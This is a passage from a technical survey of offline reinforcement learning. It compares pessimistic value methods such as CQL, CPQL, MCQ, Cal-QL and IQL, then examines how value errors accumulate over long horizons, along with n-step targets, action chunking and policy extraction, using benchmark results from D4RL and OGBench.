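On D4RL, CPQL averaged 83.5 over 15 robot locomotion datasets, compared with 67.3 for CQL. But Kim and Oh chose α and λ separately for each dataset from 56 combinations, and the best λ was 0 on four of the benchmark's 29 datasets. On two of those four, CPQL still scored well above the published CQL results, with 66.6 against 47.0 on the medium data for HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, and 31.5 against 7.9 on the random hopper data. Both runs used α = 0.1, where CQL typically uses 5 or 10. Longer targets cannot explain these gains because λ was 0, so part of CPQL's lead comes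 from a weaker penalty and other implementation details.

Training takes 42.4 seconds per thousand steps, slightly more than CQL's 40.6. Kim and Oh caution that one-step targets may work better on low-quality data.

### Loosening the penalty

Zhang and colleagues keep one-step targets and give each state an allowance before the penalty begins. They multiply the term that raises recorded actions by 1 + δ(s), where δ(s) is the smaller of χ²(s) and a tolerance Δ. The average penalty in a state becomes

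α·max(χ²(s) − Δ, 0).

A policy within the tolerance therefore has no penalty on average to offset its sampling error, however large α is. In the one-state example with α = 0.02 and Δ = 25, the policy with the highest predicted value (8.0) chooses b half the time, and its true value is 5.5.

Zhang and colleagues developed their method to handle mixed data. When they combined random and expert transitions, CQL's performance fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. The expert's actions are rare when the random share is large, so a penalty based on the behaviour policy discourages them. The method also groups similar transitions and samples the small groups more often.

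Mildly conservative Q-learning (MCQ) replaces the penalty on unseen actions with a target of their own. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give every action outside the data the value

max over recorded actions a′ of Q(s,a′) − δ,

where δ is a small positive number. Recorded actions receive the ordinary Bellman update. An unseen action can then never look best, but its value does not drop sharply either, which makes the function easier for a network to fit. The bias is that the method can never prefer an unseen action that is actually better.

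On recorded actions, MCQ's tabular update is a contraction with factor γ, and its fixed point lies between the Q-function of the behaviour policy and that of the best policy restricted to recorded actions. These results assume exact rewards and transitions. In the one-state example, b counts as recorded, so the update does not correct for b's lucky reward, and the resulting policy chooses b.

With continuous actions, MCQ draws N actions from a generative model of the behaviour policy and uses the highest of their Q-values. If the model differs from the behaviour policy by at most ε in total variation, the expected target exceeds the best recorded value by at most

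(1 − (1−2ε)^N) · r_max/(1−γ),

where r_max is the largest reward. For ε = 0.01 and the default N = 10, this is 18% of the largest possible value, so the guarantee needs a very accurate model. In the experiments, the estimates showed no overestimation. MCQ averaged 72.8 on 12 non-expert locomotion datasets, compared with 59.9 for the next best method. It depends on a weight that balances recorded and sampled actions: values from 0.7 to just below 1 generally worked, but at 0.5 or lower the Q-values collapsed.

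### A floor for later fine-tuning

Q-values that are far too low can still rank actions correctly, yet make the policy worse once the agent starts to collect new data. A mediocre new action then returns more than the estimates for good actions learned offline, and the policy switches to it. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Cal-QL* when they used CQL on a robot manipulation task. Performance dropped when online training began and recovered as the Q-values rose to a realistic scale.

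Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) stops pushing a value down once it falls below the value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. It replaces Q(s,a) in the term that lowers the policy's actions with

max( Q(s,a), V^ref(s) ),

where V^ref comes from the returns recorded in the data. The floor removes part of the underestimation, but it conflicts with pessimism if the learned policy is worse than the reference. For the policy that always plays b in the one-state example, the estimate settles at the floor of about 6.04, above the true value of 5.

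Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks. More recent results are less favourable. Kim and Oh gave each method 300,000 online steps after offline training, on nine locomotion and six AntMaze datasets. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The averages are:

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
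| Cal-QL | 66.3 | 84.4 |
| CQL, then an online method for locomotion | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| CPQL, then online multi-step learning for locomotion | 106.3 | 91.3 |
| RLPD | 96.2 | 96.3 |

RLPD is an online method that also trains on the offline data. Cal-QL avoided the initial drop but improved slowly afterwards.

### Penalties from disagreement

An uncertainty penalty would avoid CQL's excess if it matched the actual error at each state-action pair. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it by training several Q-networks. Each network i has the target

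r + γ·Q̂ᵢ(s′,a′) − c·u(s,a),

where u is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. If c·u is at least as large as the error of every update, the earlier guarantee for valid penalties applies. The bias is then small wherever the networks agree on the optimal path.

Ensemble members can agree on a wrong value, however. Suppose each member is a table trained on a random resample of the 101 transitions in the one-state example. About 37% of the resamples miss b, and all the others give it an average reward of exactly 1, so the members trained on those agree completely about b. If rewards are 0 or 1, the estimates for the well-sampled action a have a standard deviation of about 0.05 across members. The penalty would then fall on a, the wrong action, unless the members trained without b happen to start from very different values for it.

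Deng and colleagues found that an ensemble alone gave poor uncertainty estimates early in training, so they added a term that keeps the policy near the recorded actions and let its weight decay to zero. Their convergence proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm with a valid penalty.

### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action while it learns values. Its target is r + γV(s′), and V(s) summarises the Q-values of the recorded actions by an expectile. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) defines it, the τ-expectile is the number v that minimises the average of

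|τ − 1(Q(s,a) < v)| · (Q(s,a) − v)²,

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this is the mean. A larger τ gives more weight to high values, and *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that V approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1. With a table the update contracts for any fixed τ, because an expectile never moves further than the largest change in its inputs.

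The expectile also depends on how often each action occurs. In the one-state example, Q̂(b) is always 0.4 above Q̂(a), and V converges to

6 + 4τ/(τ + 100(1−τ)).

This value is 6.09 at τ = 0.7, 7.99 at τ = 0.99, and approaches 10 as τ approaches 1. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as the typical setting. At a moderate τ, the lucky reward therefore has almost no effect on the value, but neither would the reward from a rare action that really is excellent.

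IQL then learns its policy by imitating recorded actions, weighted by exp(k·(Q̂ − V)). With k = 3, the policy plays b about 3% of the time and loses 0.03. With k = 20, it plays b 97% of the time, so careful value learning does not prevent the errors caused by a policy step that is too greedy. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high expectile reduced IQL's total return by 16.2% in its tests.

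### Guarantees with neural networks

BEAR's bound allows for regression error, so it can apply to a network, but only if the error is small at every allowed action and the policy stays within the allowed set. The sampled distance enforces the second condition only approximately. The ensemble guarantee can also be stated for networks, but nobody can verify that the ensemble's disagreement covers the error. MCQ's limit on its sampled targets holds for any bounded Q-function, but its contraction result and its comparison with the behaviour policy apply only to the tabular case.

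The lower bounds for CPQL and for the penalty with an allowance assume that the Q-function can fit each update exactly. Cal-QL's floor is guaranteed only for a tabular Q-function with a large α, though Nakamoto and colleagues found that a network's values stayed at or above it on average over the states in the data. IQL still avoids unseen actions in its value targets with networks, but that does not bound the networks' errors on recorded actions.

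### Results by type of data

Kim and Oh compare the methods using both published scores and their own runs. Averaging the scores over the three locomotion robots, and over six datasets for AntMaze, shows where each method gains. PBRL and EDAC both use ensembles, and EDAC trained for three times as many steps as the other methods.

| Data | CQL | IQL | MCQ | PBRL | EDAC | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
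| random | 10.2 | 8.8 | 25.8 | 15.3 | 23.4 | 30.5 |
| medium | 57.8 | 64.0 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| medium-replay | 72.0 | 70.9 | 83.2 | 78.8 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| medium-expert | 96.4 | 95.9 | 104.3 | 104.9 | 110.6 | 106.5 |
| expert | 100.4 | 104.8 | 104.9 | 105.1 | 110.7 | 108.0 |
| AntMaze | 50.6 | 63.0 | 46.4 | – | – | 66.3 |

Less pessimism helps most on random and medium data, where a good policy has to depart from the behaviour policy. On expert data, all the methods score within about ten points of one another. MCQ's advantage disappears in AntMaze, where rewards are rare. On the two datasets from the largest maze, it scores 2.5 and 7.5, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL. EDAC's results show that an ensemble can work well without a verifiable penalty.

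| Method | Target | Source of bias | Remaining error | Data it suits or does not suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR | one step, allowed actions only | excluded good actions | rare allowed actions | good on random to expert data; can be too strict on mixtures |
| CPQL | several recorded steps, CQL penalty | pull towards the behaviour policy | sampling error; acting policy differs from the mixture | good on medium and replay data; low-quality data may need λ = 0 |
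| CQL with an allowance | one step, penalty above Δ | penalty beyond the allowance | errors within the allowance | designed for mixed random and expert data |
| MCQ | best recorded value for unseen actions | unseen actions never preferred | lucky rewards; errors in the action model | good on random and medium data; poor in the largest maze |
| Cal-QL | one step, CQL penalty with a floor | remaining underestimation above the floor | overestimates of policies below the reference | avoids the drop in fine-tuning; weak after random data |
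| Ensembles | one step minus disagreement | disagreement on the optimal path | errors the networks share | EDAC strong on medium to expert data; PBRL weak on random data |
| IQL | one step, expectile of recorded actions | rare good actions count for little | lucky rewards at high τ | good in mazes; poor on random data |

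## Error accumulation measured over long horizons

The bounds describe the worst case, but trained networks might accumulate much less error. Errors of opposite sign may cancel, or a large network may fit each target almost perfectly. Since 2025, several groups have measured this accumulation on tasks that take hundreds or thousands of steps.

### A test with complete data

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a task called the combination lock. The task has H states in a fixed random order and two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the final state, with no discounting, so the optimal value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining.

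The experiment compared ordinary DQN, which uses one-step targets, with a version that uses 64-step targets. Each agent's dataset covered the starting states and actions evenly, so neither agent needed or used pessimism or a constraint to keep it close to a behaviour policy. The test therefore measures error accumulation separately from distribution shift.

As H rose from 256 to 4,096, the success rate of one-step DQN fell faster than that of 64-step DQN. Both agents fitted their training targets about equally well, but one-step DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the episode. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network (the lagging copy that supplies the values in the targets) helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues could not rule out that a much larger network with a very low learning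 rate would eventually succeed.

### Up to a billion transitions

The same study then used four of the hardest tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks in which the agent has to reach a given goal. The four were moving eight cubes, solving two button puzzles, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The datasets ranged from one million transitions, a typical size for offline benchmarks, to one billion. To isolate sequential decision-making, the experimenters replaced images with exact state information and dropped goals that might require generalising beyond the data.

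They tested four standard methods, none of which subtracts an uncertainty penalty or uses the CQL penalty:

- SAC+BC is behaviour-regularised. It uses one-step targets and adds an imitation term to the policy's objective.
- IQL had a similar imitation term in its policy objective.
- CRL estimates the behaviour policy's values by contrastive learning, which involves no bootstrapping, and regularises its policy in the same way.
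- Flow behavioural cloning only imitates the data and has no value function.

None of the four methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100%. With two cubes or a smaller puzzle, the same methods generally improved with more data, so the way the data were collected probably did not cause the poor results.

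Enlarging SAC+BC's networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, improved its performance on some tasks, but it still mastered none. Using ten value networks instead of two made almost no difference. Weight decay, larger batches and five times as much training helped in the maze but not on the other three tasks.

Shortening the horizon worked better. SAC+BC with n-step targets, but otherwise the same networks and objectives, did substantially better on many of the tasks. Splitting the policy into one level that picks a nearby subgoal and another that reaches it also helped, but on different tasks. SHARSA, a new method, combines the two ideas. It samples several subgoals from an imitation model, picks the one with the highest n-step value, and reaches it with a policy that imitates the data. Only SHARSA and a close variant had meaningful success on all four tasks, and no method reached 100%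 on every task.

### Value error as a sum of residuals

A low training loss with large value errors may look contradictory, but Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, explain it with a short identity. Consider a deterministic chain of H steps that a fixed policy follows, without discounting. Let Qₜ be the estimated value at step t, Q^πₜ the true value and rₜ the reward. The Bellman residual is the difference between an estimate and its one-step target:

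eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁.

The true values satisfy Q^πₜ = rₜ + Q^πₜ₊₁. Writing dₜ = Qₜ − Q^πₜ for the value error and subtracting gives

eₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁.

Adding these equations from step t to the end cancels every value error except the first and the last. The value of the final state is known, so the last one is zero, and

dₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_(H−1).

The value error equals the sum of the later residuals, for any network and at any point in training. This is a special case of the earlier equation for V̂ − V^π̂, where ι was the negative of the residual.

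Training minimises L, the mean squared residual, but the value error depends on the sum of the residuals. Over a horizon of H steps, the typical error at the start is √(H·L) if the residuals are independent with mean zero, and H·√L if they all have the same sign and size. The table shows both for L = 0.01.

| Steps H | Start error, independent residuals | Start error, equal residuals |
|---|---|---|
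| 100 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 6.4 | 410 |

A small loss therefore does not guarantee accurate values. Residuals can share the same sign if, for example, all rewards are negative and regularisation pulls a network's outputs slightly towards zero, which leaves every estimate a little above its target. Discounting limits both kinds of growth once the chain is longer than the effective horizon, as it does for independent and constant errors in the geometric series.

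The square-root rule is a statistical model, not a worst-case bound. Weak correlations between residuals change only its constant, but strong ones can change the rate. In a Q-table trained to convergence, the residuals are zero, so no error accumulates.

In Xu and colleagues' own combination-lock experiment, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold as the chain lengthened eightfold, from 512 to 4,096 states. The square-root rule would give a factor of 2.8 and the linear rule a factor of 8, so neither fits. The identity still holds, which means the residuals must have grown.

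Incomplete training is one possible cause of error over long horizons. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, the target network moves 0.5% of the way to the current network at each update, so it lags by about 200 updates. If values move back one state every 200 updates, they need about 100,000 updates to cross 512 states and 820,000 to cross 4,096, even if the network fits each target instantly. The runs lasted one million updates. Longer targets both speed up this propagation and reduce the number of residuals, so the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits. Park and colleagues (2025) trained for five million updates and still found much larger errors with one-step targets than with longer ones.

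### Longer targets and suboptimal actions

With n-step targets, a chain of H steps contains only H/n residuals. But each target also follows n−1 logged actions after the first, and the learned policy might choose differently. The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the gain or loss from taking action a once and then returning to the policy. For a logged transition in a deterministic environment,

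r + V^π(s′) = V^π(s) + A^π(s,a).

Applying this at each step shows that the n−1 actions change the target by the sum of their advantages. If the policy is nearly optimal, essentially none of these advantages is positive, so they cannot cancel each other out.

Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate rule:

mean squared error at the start ≈ (H/n)·L + (1−1/n)²·H²·Ā².

Here L is the mean squared residual of the n-step regression, and Ā is the average advantage of the logged actions. The table shows the root-mean-square error for H = 1,000, with L fixed at 0.01 for every n, although longer targets are usually noisier.

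| Steps per target | Ā = 0 | Ā = −0.001 | Ā = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Longer targets help when the logged actions are nearly optimal and hurt when they are slightly worse. One trajectory can contain both kinds of actions, so no single target length suits all of it.

To test this, Xu and colleagues added wrong actions to the combination-lock data. In their mildest setting, they replaced each later action with the wrong one with probability 0.002, which left 88% of the 64-step segments unchanged. Even this made 64-step learning diverge. A mistake at state i adds i+1 steps, so one mistake near the end of the longest chain lowers a target by about 4,000. The mistakes did not affect one-step learning.

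Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, found a similar pattern on OGBench without any online training. They kept the same policy objective throughout, including an imitation term, and varied how the value targets were built. Their method trains a model to predict the state n steps ahead under the current policy, so its targets need not follow the logged actions. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

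| Value target | 50 standard tasks | 25 tasks with noisy data | 25 long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step | 35 | 23 | 5 |
| several logged steps | 52 | 23 | 13 |
| several predicted steps | 55 | 39 | 22 |

Logged steps helped on the standard and long tasks, but not when the data were highly suboptimal. Predicted steps also helped with highly suboptimal data, although they depend on an accurate model. In the giant humanoid maze, logged steps reached 46% and predicted steps only 10%. CPQL's multi-step targets face the same tradeoff.

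Chung and colleagues also tested two methods with uncertainty penalties. MOPO lowers the reward where a learned model of the environment is uncertain, while MOBILE bases its penalty on disagreement between value targets. On the standard tasks, MOPO averaged 4% and MOBILE averaged 10%. Chung and colleagues suspect that such penalties hinder learning when rewards are rare.

Over a long horizon, small penalties can add up to more than a distant reward is worth. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 after 500 steps is worth 0.61 at the start, while a penalty of only 0.002 per step adds up to 0.79 over the same path. The policy would therefore do better to stay where it is if that carries no penalty. The loss bound for pessimistic value iteration contains this sum of penalties along the optimal path. However, the experiment is not a clean test of pessimism, because MOPO and MOBILE differ from the other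 methods in more than their penalties.

### Choosing which targets to extend

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, decides separately for each logged action whether to continue a target through it. It draws N actions from an imitation model. If the target network rates the logged action at least as highly as the best of them, a gate c equals 1. Otherwise c equals 0. The target is

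Yₜ = rₜ + γ·V̄(sₜ₊₁) + γ·cₜ₊₁·( Yₜ₊₁ − Q̄(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) ),

where V̄ and Q̄ come from the target network. With c = 0, this is an ordinary one-step target. With c = 1, it also carries back what the rest of the trajectory adds to the current estimate.

In the tabular case, a gate between 0 and 1 leaves the fixed point at Q^π if it never exceeds π(a|s)/μ(a|s), where μ is the behaviour policy. This ratio is hard to compute for modern generative policies. HQL assumes that π(a|s) is proportional to μ(a|s)·exp(τQ(s,a)), so μ(a|s) cancels and the ratio depends only on Q-values. HQL can then estimate the ratio from sampled actions. As τ grows, the gate turns into the comparison with the best sampled action.

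HQL is behaviour-constrained because it chooses among actions from the imitation model, but it is not pessimistic. The gate relies on the critic's ranking, so it would accept the lucky action b in the one-state example.

On the combination lock with corrupted data, HQL had a lower error than one-step and 64-step learning at every horizon. Xu and colleagues then tested HQL on six OGBench environments with five tasks each. They trained every method for a million updates on the fixed data and another million while it interacted with the environment. Q-chunking, in the last row, is described below.

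| Method | Mean success after offline training | Mean success after online training |
|---|---|---|
| HQL | 40% | 74% |
| HQL with action chunks | 41% | 81% |
| Long-Horizon Q-Learning | 34% | 62% |
| Q-chunking | 21% | 45% |

Only the middle column measures offline learning. HQL leads Long-Horizon Q-Learning by 6 points in that column and by 12 points after online training. In the giant maze for a four-legged robot, HQL succeeded 1% of the time after offline training and 87% after online training. Much of its advantage on long tasks appears only once the agent can try actions and correct its estimates.

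HQL without its gate, trained on the same 16-step windows of data, was the weakest method on average. But HQL rarely uses long targets. About 77% of them span one step, 17% two, and 6% three or more. These shares are close to the 80%, 16% and 4% expected if the logged actions were no better than the four sampled ones and passed the gate independently. The average target is about 1.3 steps long, which would reduce the accumulated error by about 13% under the square-root rule. That seems too little to explain HQL's large lead over one-step learning. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to choosing which targets to extend.

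*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets and adds a constraint. In a deterministic environment, the optimal value of a state is at least the rewards earned by a logged sequence of actions from that state, plus the discounted optimal value of the state where the sequence ended. The method penalises estimates that violate inequalities of this kind. Its reported success rate in the giant humanoid maze is 75.7%, where one-step learning solved none of the five tasks and n-step learning did best at n = 4. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the same method reached 26% in this maze after online training, so its results depend heavily on the setup.

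### Action chunks

An action chunk is a sequence of h actions that the agent commits to in advance. Q-chunking learns the value of a whole chunk from the target

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1)·r_(h−1) + γ^h·Q̂(s_h, next chunk).

With chunks of h actions, the next value estimate is weighted by γ^h, so the worst-case factor on accumulated errors falls from 1/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ^h). With γ = 0.99 and h = 10, it falls from 100 to about 10.5. For independent errors with mean zero, the corresponding factor falls from 7.1 to 2.3. These gains depend on a chunk's value being as easy to fit as a single action's.

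A chunked Q-function takes all h actions as inputs, so its target, unlike an n-step target, does not credit the first action with the consequences of later ones. But the agent cannot react to anything that happens during a chunk until the chunk ends. Suppose that at every step one of two buttons, picked at random, gives a reward of 1, and a light shows which one just before the agent chooses. An agent that watches the light collects a reward of 10 in ten steps. With a chunk of ten actions, it can use the light only for the first and has to guess the other nine, so it collects 5.5 on average.

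A fixed dataset may hide this loss. If the behaviour policy always watched the light, every recorded chunk earned 10, and the regression will assign each a value of 10. But the recorded actions depended on information that a committed agent does not have. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) bounds the bias in chunked values when the actions in the data depend only weakly on what happens within a chunk. It also proves that, even under this condition, Q-learning can return an arbitrarily poor policy in the worst case.

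Chunks also enlarge the action space. The humanoid robot has 21 action dimensions, so a chunk of eight actions has 168, which a few samples cover thinly. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Q-chunking scored 100% after online training on a two-cube task with five action dimensions, and 0% in both humanoid mazes.

The best chunk length also varies within a task. Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a robot arm can commit to long chunks while moving freely but needs short ones near contact. Directly comparing the values of chunks of different lengths does not work when rewards are rare, because a chunk of k steps is then worth about γ^k times the value of the state it leads to, which favours the shortest chunk. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.99 for one step and 0.85 for sixteen. Gireesh and colleagues instead subtract the behaviour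 policy's value for the same length from each chunk's value and divide the result by γ^k.

In *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, Song, Park and Lee (2026) use chunks only to guide training. They train a chunked Q-function separately and add a term, weighted by β, that pulls an ordinary one-step Q-function towards it. The agent still chooses one action at a time.

Their analysis assumes that each update adds noise with mean zero and variance at most σ². Without guidance, the expected squared error is at most σ²/(1−γ²). With guidance, the two main terms are

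σ²/((1+β)²−γ²) + β²·‖Q⋆ − Q_c‖²/(1+β−γ)²,

where Q_c is the chunked Q-function. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, the first term is about half the unguided bound, and the second is a quarter of the chunked function's squared error. At β = 0.1, the first falls by more than 90%, but the second rises to 83% of that squared error. A third term depends on how sharply the Bellman update curves. The proof therefore assumes a smooth update, which a hard maximum is not.

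In purely offline tests on six groups of manipulation tasks, Chunk-Guided Q-Learning averaged 76%, compared with 57% for Q-chunking and 38% for one-step learning with the same type of policy. With three cubes, the scores were 94%, 83% and 10%. DEAS, another method based on action sequences, averaged 71% and beat Chunk-Guided Q-Learning on two of the six groups. On three navigation tasks, one-step learning did better than Chunk-Guided Q-Learning, averaging 49% compared with 35%. Song and colleagues attribute this to poor chunked policies in locomotion, which make the chunked values unreliable and cause the guidance to pass errors to the one-step function.

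Better scores with action chunks do not prove that the values are more accurate. Park and Levine (2026) observe in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that policies trained by imitation often fail completely when they react at every step instead of using chunks, even though imitation involves no bootstrapping. To study such effects, they built OCBench, a set of robot tasks whose scripted data resemble human demonstrations.

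Xu and colleagues compared value targets on eight OCBench tasks, using a chunk length of 25 for every method. After online training, HQL with chunks averaged 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. Chunking alone cannot explain this difference, though the experiment used only one random seed. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) notes that chunks shorten the horizon only by a constant factor, and adds a second policy that sets subgoals.

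### Policy extraction and generalisation

Accurate values are useful only if the policy can exploit them. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argued that the policy is often the weaker part. They used methods that finish learning values before training the policy, and ran them 15,488 times across eight environments, varying the amount of data for each stage separately.

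One study compared two common ways to extract a policy from a Q-function. Advantage-weighted regression is the weighted imitation that IQL normally uses. DDPG+BC adjusts the policy's action to raise its Q-value, with an imitation term to keep it near the data. DDPG+BC did about as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task, it scored 191 and advantage-weighted regression scored 99 with the same Q-function. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value-learning method.

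The exception was a large maze with rare rewards and long, suboptimal trajectories. There, policies based on IQL's values scored between 12 and 24, while those based on the behaviour policy's values scored 0 with every extraction method. Accumulated value errors should matter most in this type of task.

Park and colleagues (2024) continued training IQL policies online on six tasks and measured how far the policies' actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the gap narrowed on states the policy itself visited but hardly changed on states from the dataset. The offline policies had apparently learned about as much as they could on familiar states but failed to generalise to unfamiliar ones. Accordingly, data with wider coverage often improved performance even when the recorded actions were worse.

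A shift in the distribution of states would produce the same result, so this finding is compatible with the theory of fitted Q-iteration. But it challenges the idea that more pessimism about actions is the best remedy. DDPG+BC relies on the slope of the Q-function more directly than weighted regression does, so its success does not show that values are unimportant.

Later experiments support both explanations. The 2025 scaling study by Park and colleagues used DDPG+BC for IQL and CRL, tried more expressive policies, and excluded goals that might require generalisation. One-step methods still failed on long tasks, and n-step targets alone often helped. Xu and colleagues took two other methods, which extract policies in different ways, and changed only their value targets. After online training, both methods improved on all four tasks, and one rose from 1% to 80% with three cubes. But in the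 study by Park and colleagues, a two-level imitation policy with no value function succeeded on some tasks where ordinary imitation failed.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) identifies another long-horizon problem that does not require value errors. Zhou et al. trained imitation policies on goals at various distances, then tested them with a perfect planner that supplied only nearby subgoals. Policies trained on distant goals did much worse than those trained on nearer ones. Many different paths lead to a distant goal, so the goal often gives little information about the next action, and networks trained on such goals became less sensitive to goals in general. Policies trained by reinforcement learning had a milder form of the same problem.
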